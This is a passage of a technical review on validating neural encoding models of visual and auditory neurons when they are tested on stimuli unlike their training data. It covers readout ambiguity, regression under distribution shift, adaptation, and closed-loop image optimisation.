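When the unfamiliar stimuli need their own session, the experimenter can mix in some familiar ones, but a handful is too few to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. The standard error of a correlation $\rho$ measured on $n$ images is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.28 with the eight natural scenes in NSD-synthetic and 0.05 with 200 scenes. Eight scenes are only enough to check that the responses look broadly normal.

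Tasks are easier to compare if they alternate within the session, as they did in NSD-synthetic. Gifford and colleagues pooled the two tasks, but anyone with the data could score them separately. Attention may matter too. When participants watched a small central dot for changes in brightness, one was right 98% of the time and another 76%.

Neurons can respond sooner to one kind of stimulus than to another. In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) recorded from V1 in cats while showing noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. Their full article of the same title (2022) reports that cells mostly fired more, and with shorter delays, to the natural scenes. A model fitted to noise would then predict the right response to natural scenes slightly too late. Shifting its predictions earlier by a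 few milliseconds and scoring them again would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from timing alone.

Eye movements can also differ between stimulus types. The experiment in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* dealt with this by having the animal keep its gaze still while it watched a film that imitated what would pass through a neuron's part of the visual field if the animal were looking around a scene. The researchers stopped any trial in which the gaze strayed by more than 0.35 degrees.

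### Readout weights that the training stimuli leave open

If the recording passes these checks, the next suspect is the readout. The invented neuron from earlier responds to edge density $e$ and ignores contrast $c$. Suppose the core contains both features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider readouts of the form

$$\hat r = t\,c+(1-t)\,e$$

The correct readout has $t=0$. If the two features have a correlation of $q$ in some set of stimuli, the mean squared error there, before adding any noise, is

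$$E=2t^2(1-q)$$

When $q=1$, the error is zero for every $t$, so all these weightings fit equally well. The correlation would be slightly weaker in real film, so the table uses 0.98 for film and 0 for gratings.

| Weight on contrast ($t$) | Error on film | Error on gratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 |

The neuron's response has a variance of 1, so an error of 2 is worse than always predicting the average. Every wrong readout has an error 50 times larger on gratings than on film.

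With a long enough film, one could in principle identify the right weights, but noise makes this slow. If the noise has a variance of 9, even a perfect model can reach a single-trial correlation of only 0.32. The average squared error on film is then 9.00 for the correct readout and 9.01 for an even split. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 14,400 independent frames of film, but only about 300 gratings.

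Ridge regression settles the matter by shrinking whatever the data determine poorly. It helps to describe each stimulus by the sum and the difference of its two features, scaled to keep distances the same. Along each of these directions, ridge regression recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{Pv}{Pv+\alpha}$$

of the correct weight, where $P$ is the number of training stimuli, $v$ is their variance along that direction and $\alpha$ is the penalty. In the film, the variance is 1.98 along the sum and 0.02 along the difference. With 1,000 frames and a penalty of 20, the model recovers 99% of the weight along the sum but only half of it along the difference. Converted back, that gives a weight of about 0.75 on edge density and 0.25 on contrast.

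Without noise, this readout's predictions have a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron's responses on film and 0.95 on gratings. The drop is small because the readout has only two features. A readout from a pretrained network may use thousands, and natural images vary very little along many combinations of them, so its accuracy could fall further.

### Regression theory under shift

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) worked out the average error of ridge regression and kernel regression for any number of features. Kernel regression replaces an explicit list of features with a measure of similarity between stimuli. The fraction of each weight that a model learns has the same form as above, except that an effective penalty replaces $\alpha$. The effective penalty can be larger than the one the modeller chose, particularly when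 there are few stimuli.

The theory measures the shift with an overlap matrix, which compares how much the test and training stimuli vary along each direction and is the identity matrix when the two distributions match. In the example of the invented neuron, the diagonal entries are $1/1.98=0.51$ for the sum and $1/0.02=50$ for the difference. Gratings have about half of film's variance along the sum, which the model learns well from film, and 50 times film's variance along the difference, which it learns badly. Neither number depends on the neuron, so an experimenter can compute the matrix from the core's features before recording any responses to the unfamiliar stimuli.

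Canatar and colleagues also solved a special case exactly. Suppose that the training stimuli vary equally along $M$ directions and not at all along the rest, that the response depends on $N$ directions, and that the test stimuli have variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ along every direction. If $M$ is less than $N$, the error approaches a floor as the training set grows:

$$E\to\tilde\sigma^2\sum_{k=M+1}^{N}\beta_k^2$$

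Here $\beta_k$ is the correct weight along direction $k$. If contrast and edge density always varied together in training, the missing direction would be the difference between them. The squared weight along that direction is 0.5, so the error floor would be 0.5 however much such film the model was trained on. This is the error in the table for an even split.

In simulations with 120-dimensional inputs, the response depended on 60 dimensions, but mostly on 40. Training inputs that varied along only 30 or 40 dimensions left an error that more samples couldn't remove. But with fewer than 60 samples, inputs that varied along the 40 important dimensions gave a lower error than inputs that varied along all 60, because the model had fewer weights to learn. An experimenter with very little recording time may therefore do better with a narrower set of training stimuli, even if the model will later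 be used on a wider one.

A shift can also make the test easier. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines and changed how often each appeared in the test. Depending on the frequencies they chose, the error was higher or lower than on a test that matched the training set. In the two-feature case, the error disappears on any stimuli in which contrast and edge density rise together. Unfamiliar photographs might well have this property, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that the readout is right.

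The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, although its predictions closely matched the simulations. The theory applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel regression, as very wide ones can. It also assumes that the same function produces the responses in training and testing, so it does not cover a neuron that changes how it responds to stimuli between the two.

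### Refitting the readout on a few unfamiliar stimuli

To find out whether the features or the weights caused the fall in accuracy, a researcher can freeze the core, add some unfamiliar stimuli to the training set and refit only the readout. A few unfamiliar stimuli may be enough, as the formula for ridge regression shows. Along the difference between the two features, 1,000 frames of film contribute $1{,}000\times0.02=20$ units of variation, while 50 gratings contribute 50. Adding the gratings raises the recovered fraction of the weight from 50% to 78% and reduces the error on new gratings from 0.125 to 0.025.

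If the core had encoded only contrast, the extra gratings would not have helped, because no weight on contrast can reproduce a response that varies independently of contrast.

The test is most informative when the researcher fits three readouts, one to familiar stimuli, one to unfamiliar stimuli and one to both, and scores each on held-out stimuli of both kinds. Near-copies of an image should all go in either the fitting set or the held-out set. It's also worth fitting a fourth readout to familiar stimuli alone, with as many stimuli as the combined set, because any additional data might raise the score a little.

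| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The joint readout predicts both kinds about as well as the separate readouts do | The core has the features, and the familiar stimuli left the weights open |
| Each separate readout predicts its own kind well, but the joint readout does not | The neuron changed its rule, or the features imitate the right ones only within one kind |
| No readout predicts the unfamiliar kind, despite reliable responses and plenty of data | The core lacks the features |

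Ren and Bashivan's readouts for V4 worked on the synthetic images they were fitted to but hardly transferred back to natural ones. This failure could belong in either of the first two rows. The two-feature example doesn't account for it, because there the gratings reveal both weights, so a readout fitted to them would also work on film. The synthetic images may leave other weights undetermined, or the neurons may respond to them by a different rule. A joint readout, fitted to both kinds of image, would help to decide between these explanations.

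A refit can succeed even if the core lacks the feature the neuron uses. Suppose the neuron responds to edge density, but the core has a unit for stripe width and none for edge density. In gratings that fill the screen, finer stripes mean more edges, so the refitted readout can use width as a substitute, but it will fail again on dots. Scoring the refitted model on another unfamiliar stimulus type, without refitting it again, would reveal this.

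If refitting fails to restore accuracy, the result is also ambiguous when the core has far more features than there are stimuli to fit. A researcher can refit with 50, 100 and 200 stimuli and check whether the score is still rising. If it is, the core may have the features needed to predict the responses. If the score has levelled off, those features are missing from the chosen layer, but another layer of the same network may have them, as Ren and Bashivan's results for later layers suggest.

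A model can sometimes learn better features without new kinds of training stimuli. *Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli in mouse visual cortex* describes a later version of ViV1T, the transformer that came third in Sensorium 2023. Trained on natural films, it predicted responses to both natural and artificial moving stimuli better than earlier models. At least part of the earlier models' error on artificial stimuli therefore came from their design or fitting, not from a lack of artificial stimuli in training.

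Refitting the readout has a more basic limitation, which physiologists encountered long before deep networks. If a neuron changes its rule for unfamiliar stimuli, a readout fitted to those responses will learn the new rule, and a large improvement will look like a correction of bad weights.

### Receptive fields from natural and artificial stimuli

Their usual model was a linear-nonlinear model, which multiplies each part of the stimulus by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a firing rate through a fixed curve. The weights estimate the neuron's receptive field. For a neuron that responds to sound, they cover a range of frequencies and the recent past, and physiologists call them a spectrotemporal receptive field. If a neuron worked this way, fitting the model to natural and to artificial stimuli should give the same weights, apart from estimation error.

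Those errors can be large, because natural sounds have strong correlations and a recording has a limited length. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found a way to allow for them. They recorded from the same neurons in auditory cortex during natural calls and artificial sounds with shifting ripples of energy across frequencies. The two sets of sounds had similar frequency content, average power and rates of modulation. They could detect a receptive field in 62% of cells with the calls and 68% with the ripples.

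They then simulated neurons that followed a linear model, estimated receptive fields from the simulated spikes and measured how far the two estimates differed. In many real cells, the preferred frequency, delay, bandwidth and overall shape differed by more than the simulation predicted, so estimation error in a linear neuron can't account for the whole difference. Researchers can run the same control on any encoding model by simulating responses from the fitted model, adding realistic noise, repeating the transfer test on the simulated data and checking whether the real loss of accuracy is larger.

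But the result leaves open whether the neurons changed or were never linear. A fixed nonlinear neuron will also give different linear estimates for different sounds, just as straight lines fitted to different parts of a curve will have different slopes. *Dynamic spectrotemporal feature selectivity in the auditory midbrain* reports a large difference of this kind. Receptive fields typically had a single excitatory region for quiet sounds, and for loud sounds they typically also had one or more inhibitory regions. A model fitted only to quiet sounds would typically lack this inhibition, and its failure on loud sounds would look like the result of a missing feature.

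*Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* also shows that the choice of model matters. The researchers fitted a convolutional network to responses to ordinary photographs, then used it to predict which small alterations to other photographs would affect a ganglion cell. A linear-nonlinear model can't reproduce preferences that change from one photograph to another, because it applies the same receptive field to every image. A researcher who had tried only that model might have concluded that the cells were changing their response rule.

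### Retinal models moved between noise and film

Vystrčilová and colleagues combined a transfer test with a partial refit in 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They showed each retina white noise, in which small squares flicker independently, and then a natural film with simulated eye movements. For each cell they fitted one linear-nonlinear model to the noise and another to the same number of frames of film. The spatial part of each receptive field had a centre and an opposing surround.

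Freezing the spatial part and refitting everything else to the other kind of stimulus tested whether the spatial part carried over. This removes differences in timing and overall response size from the comparison. The scores are correlations with each cell's average response. The transferred scores are approximate because they come from subtracting the reported losses.

| Cell type | Noise, native | Noise, spatial part from film | Film, native | Film, spatial part from noise |
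|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Large OFF | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Comparison with native models shows why a raw drop in accuracy can mislead. With the spatial part fitted to film, the model of ON parasol cells scored 0.83 on film and 0.54 on noise, a drop of 0.29. A native model, fitted to noise, scored only 0.62 on noise, so the transferred filter accounts for 0.08 of the drop, and the other 0.21 remains even without the transfer. OFF midget cells had a smaller drop, from 0.73 to 0.54, but their native model scored 0.74 on noise, so essentially all of the drop came from the transfer.

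Noise in the responses doesn't explain these results. The averages of odd and even repeats had a correlation of 0.77 for both kinds of stimulus. After the Spearman-Brown correction, the ceiling is about 0.93 for each.

The receptive fields fitted to film also had a stronger surround than those fitted to noise in all four cell types, and a larger centre in the midget cells. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to the statistics of the stimulus. They also consider whether film constrains the weights less than noise does, which would explain why spatial parts fitted to film transferred worse. They argue against this because ganglion cells are known to have a surround, so if noise gave the more accurate receptive fields, those fields would include one.

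This argument shows that something differs between the conditions, but it doesn't establish adaptation. A fixed circuit whose surround responds only when a large area brightens or darkens together would give the same result, because that happens often in film and rarely in white noise. The film also always came after the noise, so any slow change in the isolated retina would affect the comparison. Showing the noise again after the film would have tested for this.

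Efficient coding, the usual explanation for such adaptation, is also only partly successful. Under this theory, a stronger surround should remove the predictable, coarse patterns that dominate natural scenes and so even out the signal across coarse and fine detail. The ON parasol receptive fields fitted to film evened it out by 10%, compared with 3% for those fitted to noise and 88% for a filter designed for the purpose. The effect was negligible in the other three cell types.

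Accuracy fell less here when models fitted to noise were tested on film than earlier retinal work had reported, but the small drop may be misleading. Coarse patterns account for most of the variation in film, and the receptive fields fitted to noise and to film differ mainly in how they treat fine detail. Two models can therefore make similar predictions for film even if they describe much of what a cell does differently.

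Earlier studies of V1, including the one by Sinz and colleagues in mice, found that models transferred better from film to noise than from noise to film. The retinal result is the opposite, so natural film isn't always the better training set, and researchers have to test which one transfers better for each brain area and kind of model.

### A shared probe for changes in the response rule

Vystrčilová and colleagues suggest an experiment that would isolate a change in the neuron, although they didn't have the data for it. The experimenter shows the same probe stimulus, such as a short set of flashes or gratings, during blocks of film and blocks of noise, and compares the neuron's responses without using the model. If the responses match, the fall in accuracy probably comes from the model's features or weights, not from a change in how the neuron responds to stimuli like the probe. Alternating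 the blocks several times keeps slow drift in the recording from being mistaken for an effect of the stimulus.

An effect that appears immediately after a switch may come from a fixed nonlinear response to the last few frames, while one that builds up over seconds and fades again points to adaptation. Each block has to last long enough for the effect to develop.

*Long-lasting context dependence constrains neural encoding models in rodent auditory cortex* (Asari and Zador, 2009) measured how long a sound affects responses to later sounds, using recordings of the inputs to single neurons in anaesthetised rats. A sound rarely changed a neuron's excitation or inhibition for much more than 100 milliseconds, but the size of that change could depend on sounds from up to about four seconds earlier, an influence that decayed with a time constant of about one second. Neurons in the thalamus, the stage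 before the cortex, adapted only over about 100 milliseconds, so the longer effect must arise in the cortex. Asari and Zador suggest that it occurs because synapses there weaken with use.

With a time constant of one second, about 37% of the influence remains after one second and 2% after four. In that part of the brain, an experimenter can therefore compare two nearly settled states by leaving out the first four seconds after each switch. The transition is the most useful part of the recording for modeling the adaptation.

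The length of a model's input limits what it can learn. Vystrčilová and colleagues' filters covered about 350 milliseconds, too short to capture an effect that lasts for seconds. Lengthening the input is an easy check to make before running new experiments.

### Whether to blame the model when a neuron adapts

Physiologists have long disagreed about how differently the brain processes natural and artificial stimuli. Mante, Bonin and Carandini (2008) cite the suggestion that the two may engage entirely different mechanisms, but argue that we ultimately need to understand responses to image sequences of any complexity. On that view, adaptation is part of what a neuron does, so a model that leaves it out is incomplete, and a low score on unfamiliar stimuli fairly reflects that.

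Some models include photoreceptor adaptation. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation* (2024) compared convolutional networks with and without a front end that imitates how photoreceptors adapt to light. The recordings came from 57 parasol cells in the primate retina during checkerboard noise and naturalistic films. The two stimuli had the same average brightness, but the light level in the films changed widely and fast. The adapting front end improved predictions for natural stimuli. *Author Correction* (Idrees, Manookin and colleagues, 2025) corrected several of the figures, so the size of the improvement should come from the corrected version.

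*Spectral tuning of adaptation supports coding of sensory context in auditory cortex* applies a similar approach to hearing, with data from 200 neurons in five ferrets. The ferrets listened to two narrow bands of noise, each rising and falling in loudness like a different natural call, so the timing was natural but the frequencies were simple. Models whose inputs weakened with use, separately for different frequencies, accounted for effects of earlier sounds that standard models could not.

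The opposing view is that a model can't learn adaptation from data in which the neuron's state never changes. Divisive normalisation makes the point concrete. In this common account of adaptation, which *Adaptation in the visual cortex* reviews, the activity of other neurons divides a neuron's response, and recent stimuli can change the strength of the division. Let $d$ be the drive from the current stimulus and $m$ the recent average contrast, and compare two possible neurons:

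$$r_1=\frac{d}{1+m}\qquad\qquad r_2=\frac{d}{2}$$

If $m$ stays at 1 throughout training, both neurons respond with $d/2$, so no model could distinguish them from the training data. When the contrast rises to 3, the first neuron's response falls to $d/4$ while the second's stays the same. This is the same problem as the contrast shortcut, except that here the training set doesn't determine how the response depends on the history of the stimulus.

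A model's failure can be blamed on its training data only to the extent that those data are uniform. White noise with fixed contrast is nearly uniform, since its statistics hardly change. Natural films contain bright and dark scenes, and busy and empty ones, so they provide at least some evidence about adaptation. If a model's input covers several seconds of such film and the model still fails on a shared probe, it has missed something it could have learned. If its input covers only a third of a second, the modeller has ruled out slow adaptation by design.

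None of this justifies adjusting the score, because the model's predictions for gratings are still wrong even if nothing in its training data could have corrected them. But the cause does affect what to do next. Where the training data never varied the neuron's state, the easiest remedy is usually to record its responses to film whose contrast and brightness switch every few seconds. A modeller who can't record more can build in an adaptation mechanism with properties measured in other experiments, as with the photoreceptors. Testing the model on switches withheld from training, such as those from very low to very high contrast, would then show whether it has learned how the neuron adapts or only how it responds in the states covered by the training data.

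## Using a model that passes for simulated experiments

A model's score is an average over a fixed set of stimuli. A simulated experiment usually depends on something narrower, such as the angle at which a neuron's response peaks or the one image in a million that excites it most. A good score may therefore support some simulated experiments but provide very little evidence about others.

### A core trained on eight mice

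Wang and colleagues tested their mouse model using both scores on unfamiliar stimuli and a simulated experiment. They trained its core on about 66,000 neurons from six visual areas in eight mice, then froze it. For each of four new mice, they fitted the rest of the model using responses to between 4 and 76 minutes of film. As a control, they trained the whole model, including the core, on that mouse's data alone. The two versions differ only in the core, so any gap between them comes from pooling data across animals.

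Neither version was trained on any of the five unfamiliar stimulus types, which Sensorium later used too. The pooled core gave more accurate predictions for all five. For drifting Gabors, for example, it passed a normalised correlation of 0.55 with 16 minutes of film from a new mouse, while the single-mouse models needed more than an hour of film to reach that level.

Training on other mice's responses to film probably helps with Gabors because, with more film, the core can rely less on shortcuts such as contrast. Changes to the model's design had smaller effects. Training with Poisson likelihood instead of squared error improved accuracy by 9.6%, and using filters that span time as well as space improved it by 0.88%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their gain to the amount of data.

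The pooled core was also applied to data from MICrONS, a project that recorded from more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then sliced the tissue to map its wiring under an electron microscope. Each of the 14 recordings had only about 42 minutes of training film. Models trained on a single recording reached normalised correlations of 0.48 to 0.65 on new film, and the pooled core raised this range to 0.58 to 0.76. Nobody can record from those neurons again, so any further experiment on them has to be a simulation.

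The readout weights of the MICrONS neurons also predicted anatomy, although the model wasn't trained on anatomical data. A classifier given only these weights identified a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). The weights therefore carry biological information, but a model can have such weights and still fail to predict the neurons' responses to some stimuli.

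### Whether simulated neurons have the right tuning

Many simulated experiments measure tuning, such as which orientation a neuron prefers. A correlation score is a poor guide to tuning. Suppose a neuron's response to orientation $\theta$ follows $\cos 2(\theta-\theta_0)$, and the model predicts the same curve shifted by $\delta$. The correlation between the two curves over all orientations is $\cos 2\delta$, so a model that places the peak 15° away from the true one still has a correlation of 0.87. A correlation of 0.55 could mean that the curve is shifted by 28°, or that the peak is in the right place and the rest of the curve is wrong.

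Wang and colleagues therefore compared the peaks directly. They showed directional pink noise to three new mice, simulated the same experiment on the digital twins, and estimated the preferred orientation of about 30,000 neurons from both the real and the simulated responses. They grouped the neurons by an orientation selectivity index, which is higher for more strongly tuned neurons and was calculated from the simulated responses.

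| Simulated selectivity index | Share of neurons | Median error in preferred orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 11% | 4° |
| Above 0.3 | 43% | 7° |
| 0.3 or below | 57% | Not given in the main text |

Two orientations can differ by at most 90°, so guessing would give a median error of 45°. The errors of 4° and 7° are small by comparison, and they include recording noise as well as the model's mistakes. But the 43% includes the most selective 11%, and at least half of those neurons have errors below 7°, so the neurons with an index between 0.3 and 0.5 must have a median error of at least 7°.

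A weakly tuned neuron has no clear peak, so the estimates of its preferred angle from the model and from the recording will both be noisy, and a large disagreement between them may not mean the model is wrong. To check, an experimenter could estimate the angle separately from two halves of the recorded repeats. If the halves disagree as much as the model and the recording do, the experimenter can't tell from this recording whether the model is wrong.

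Grouping neurons by the simulated index makes sense because it is the only index available to someone who has recorded only responses to film. That person can keep the strongly tuned neurons and expect errors of a few degrees. The simulated index also matched the recorded one well. Results for position were similar. The flashing dots revealed only weak spatial tuning in most neurons, but for the most strongly tuned ones, the simulated and recorded centres were about 2° of visual angle apart.

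Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can use a validated model to measure tuning and free recording time for other work. Their results justify this for the orientation of strongly tuned neurons, but don't automatically extend to other properties, such as how a neuron responds to two overlapping gratings.

### Closed-loop checks

An experimenter may also use a twin to find the image that excites a neuron most. No fixed test set can confirm the result, because the image doesn't exist until the program has made it. To confirm it, the experimenter has to show the image to the animal.

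In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a model to design images meant to strongly excite individual neurons. On the first day, they showed five mice 5,000 photographs, plus 100 more that they repeated ten times, while recording over 2,000 V1 neurons in each mouse. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network on the responses and chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well. For each of these neurons, they started from a random image and changed it step by step to raise the predicted response. Over the following days, they found the same neurons again under the microscope and showed the mice the images, adjusted to equal brightness and contrast.

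Strong firing alone would prove little, since another image might have produced more. Walker and colleagues therefore set each optimised image against four rivals.

| Rival image | Neurons that responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
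| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The Gabor result matters most for theory, because textbooks describe V1 neurons as detectors of oriented edges, which Gabors resemble. Many of the optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes instead. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse, and the comparison with photographs was fairly weak because there were only 5,000 of them.

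In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran a similar loop in macaque V4. Ren and Bashivan later used the synthetic images from that work to test models on unfamiliar stimuli.

A closed-loop experiment tests the peak of a neuron's response but leaves most of its other responses untested. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* points out that no single best image can summarise a cell whose preferences change from one photograph to another. A model could predict the peak correctly and still be wrong about responses to the ordinary images that make up nearly all of what an animal sees.

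### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

A search for the highest predicted response tends to find images for which the prediction is too high, because the search program can't distinguish them from images that truly excite the neuron. The V4 synthetic images therefore probably put AlexNet at a disadvantage.

The effect can be large even in a model that passes every other test. For example, a model of the invented neuron that responds only to edge density might have a readout with the correct weight of 1 on edge density and a wrong weight of 0.1 on each of 100 other features. In natural images, edge density has a variance of 1 and each other feature has a variance of 0.01. If the features are independent, the wrong weights add an error variance of $100\times0.1^2\times0.01=0.01$, and the model's correlation with the neuron is 0.995.

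An out-of-distribution test might vary ten of the other features as much as it varies edge density. The error variance then rises to $10\times0.1^2=0.1$ and the correlation falls to 0.95, which most modellers would consider very good.

Now let a program optimise an image with a fixed total strength $A$, meaning that the squares of all 101 features add up to $A^2$. The highest prediction comes from making each feature proportional to its weight. The squared weights add up to $1+100\times0.1^2=2$, so

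$$\text{predicted response}=\sqrt2\,A,\qquad \text{actual response}=\frac{A}{\sqrt2}$$

The neuron gives half the predicted response. An image containing only edges would have produced a response of $A$, so the response to the optimised image is also 29% below the response to the best one. The fixed tests did not reveal this because each varied only a few features strongly, whereas the program could use all of them at once.

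Several precautions help. The program can stay closer to the training data by choosing among photographs instead of drawing its own image. It can also average the predictions of several models, and the experimenter can score the finished image on a second model. But two models fitted to the same recordings will share any error that the recordings don't rule out. For instance, two ridge regressions that both split the weight between contrast and edge density will agree, but their agreement won't be evidence that the split is correct. Walker and colleagues also state that predictions from such models need experimental verification.

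### Stimuli on which two models disagree

The same search is more useful for comparing two models. It can find an image for which they predict different responses, and recording the actual response can then show which model is wrong.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this method for models of how people recognise things. Take two networks, A and B, that read handwritten digits. Let $p_A(7)$ be the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7, and so on. To find an image that A reads as a 7 and B as a 3, a program starts from noise and raises the score

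$$c=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is high only if both networks are confident and contradict each other. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75, and made them for every pair among nine networks. They then asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and in 100 ordinary images of digits.

The ranking of the networks depended on the images. A network that models how each digit's images vary predicted people's ratings best over the whole set, but ordinary classifiers did better on the ordinary digits. In a second experiment, with seven networks and small photographs of ten kinds of object, the best network overall was again not the best on ordinary photographs. No network reached the noise ceiling in either experiment. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, people often recognized nothing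 in it, which is evidence against both classifiers.

These experiments measured human judgements, and neurons don't name digits. For a neuron, the equivalent is an image for which two models predict very different firing. This saves a great deal of recording. Suppose the predictions differ by $\Delta$, single responses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and one of the models is right. For the average response to fall on the correct side of the midpoint by two standard errors, the experimenter needs

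$$n=\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

repeats. If the predictions for a typical photograph differ by $0.2\sigma$, that is 400 repeats of one image. If a program finds an image for which they differ by $2\sigma$, it is four.

Physiologists have known about this advantage for some time. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, a 2013 review, notes that experimenters usually compare models after the recording, when it is too late to show the stimuli that would separate them. It found very little work in which experimenters chose such stimuli while recording from single neurons in living animals. Prince and colleagues' test of two networks in monkeys is a recent exception to comparing models afterwards.

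The method can only rank the models being compared. If both models share an error, no image will reveal it through a difference in their predictions, so the higher-ranked model still needs a separate test.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

Studies published in 2026 use digital twins to support much more ambitious claims than which orientation a neuron prefers. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked which changes to an image leave a neuron's response high. For each neuron, they used the model to find the image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible but each kept at least 85% of that predicted response.

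Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to any piece of a particular texture in the other. The researchers made several claims about these neurons, and the support differs from claim to claim.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many different images excite the same neuron | Recorded from the same neurons |
| The field has a fixed part and a variable part | Recorded from the same neurons |
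| The neurons prefer object boundaries | Simulated responses only |
| Neurons pass signals on to neurons that tolerate more variation | Real wiring, simulated tolerance |

Recordings from 500 neurons in eight mice supported the first two claims. The varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, below the 85% that the model predicted. The controls make this convincing. Images made by changing the best image in random directions stayed closer to it than the varied images did, but evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images. Ding and colleagues also built images to match the two-part description, which evoked 86% of the response to the varied images. When they used a single texture for the whole field instead, the response was 31%.

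The model predicted high tolerance for most of these neurons, but a random sample of reliable, well-predicted neurons gave similar results. That sample represents about 79% of the recorded neurons.

The evidence about object boundaries is weaker. The researchers ran over a million pieces of bird photographs through the model, then replaced the birds and their backgrounds with gratings. For 99.1% of the simulated neurons, the best of these artificial images contained a boundary. This could reflect mouse vision, but it could also come from a bias in the model's core, which all the neurons share, so a bias there would affect nearly all of them. Checking would take one more session with each mouse, to measure whether each neuron responds more strongly to its best image with a boundary or its best image without one.

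Ding and colleagues based their claim about wiring on the MICrONS mouse, but they couldn't show it new images. Instead, they used a model of its responses to film to simulate responses to photographs. They then trained a second model on the simulated responses and used it to measure each neuron's tolerance. To validate this method, they repeated it in three living mice. The resulting images worked well, evoking 80% of the response to the best image. But the tolerance index correlated at only 0.46 with the index from a model trained directly on recorded responses to photographs.

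The index is noisy, and the effect is small. Tolerance rose by an average of 0.16 from one neuron to the next across 706 real connections, compared with 0.14 across pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting (p = 0.04). Only 19 neurons supplied the outgoing connections. Random error in the index would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create a spurious one, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. But if the error depends on how well the model predicts each neuron, and well-predicted neurons also have more of their connections mapped, it could create a spurious difference.

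### Images that suppress neurons

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million photographs through models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons and kept the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. Many neurons fired steadily to a grey screen, and for these the photographs with the lowest predicted responses had as much in common with one another as those with the highest. The researchers conclude that such neurons signal two features, one by firing more and the other by firing less.

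The monkeys were not shown the selected images. The paper states that its conclusions "rely heavily on in silico analyses" and offers two partial checks.

From the test photographs the monkeys had seen, the researchers took the one with the lowest predicted response for each neuron and looked up the recorded response. For neurons that fire steadily, it was usually below the response to a grey screen. For neurons that stay nearly silent except for a few images, the model couldn't identify the image with the lowest response, so the researchers left these neurons out of the later analyses of suppression. This is good evidence that the models can rank ordinary photographs. But there were only 75 test photographs for V1, and the lowest of 75 is a far less extreme choice than the lowest of 1.2 million. Prediction errors would be concentrated in the images selected from the larger set.

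The other check uses separately trained models, which also predicted extreme responses to the selected images. Karantzas and colleagues take this as confirmation that the images reflect real tuning. The agreement rules out accidents of a single training run and, in V4, some effects of the network's design, because the second model had a different design. It can't rule out errors that come from the recordings, since both models were trained on the same data.

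The models also predicted that images selected for one monkey's neurons would produce extreme responses in the other's. The V1 models for both monkeys shared a core, and the V4 models all used the same pretrained network, so some of the agreement between monkeys may come from these shared networks.

The researchers kept only neurons whose correlation to average was above 0.4, which was 98% of neurons in V1 but 52% in V4. A statement about "many V4 neurons" therefore covers only the half that the model predicts well.

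### Looming shadows in the superior colliculus

The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps a mouse flee from predators. In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (Qiu, Schmors and colleagues, 2026), the twin represents the endings of the nerve fibres that run from the eye to this structure. The researchers trained it only on natural films, using 17,272 endings that responded reliably, out of 63,747 recorded. They then compared its predictions with recorded responses to moving bars and to "chirps", full-screen flickers that change in speed and contrast. The twin predicted both well, and its preferred directions closely matched the recorded ones.

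With that support, Qiu and colleagues simulated a stimulus that the mice had not seen, a dark shape that grows as if it were approaching. An object of half-width $l$, approaching at speed $|v|$ and with time $t$ left before it hits, covers an angle $\theta$ given by

$$\tan\frac{\theta}{2}=\frac{l}{|v|\,t}$$

If a cell's response peaks when the object reaches a certain angular size, the time from the peak to collision is proportional to $l/|v|$. The researchers found a small group of response types with this property, peaking at angles of about 10° to 15°. For an object with a half-width of 10 centimetres approaching at a metre per second, this would give roughly 0.8 to 1.1 seconds of warning, ignoring delays in the nervous system.

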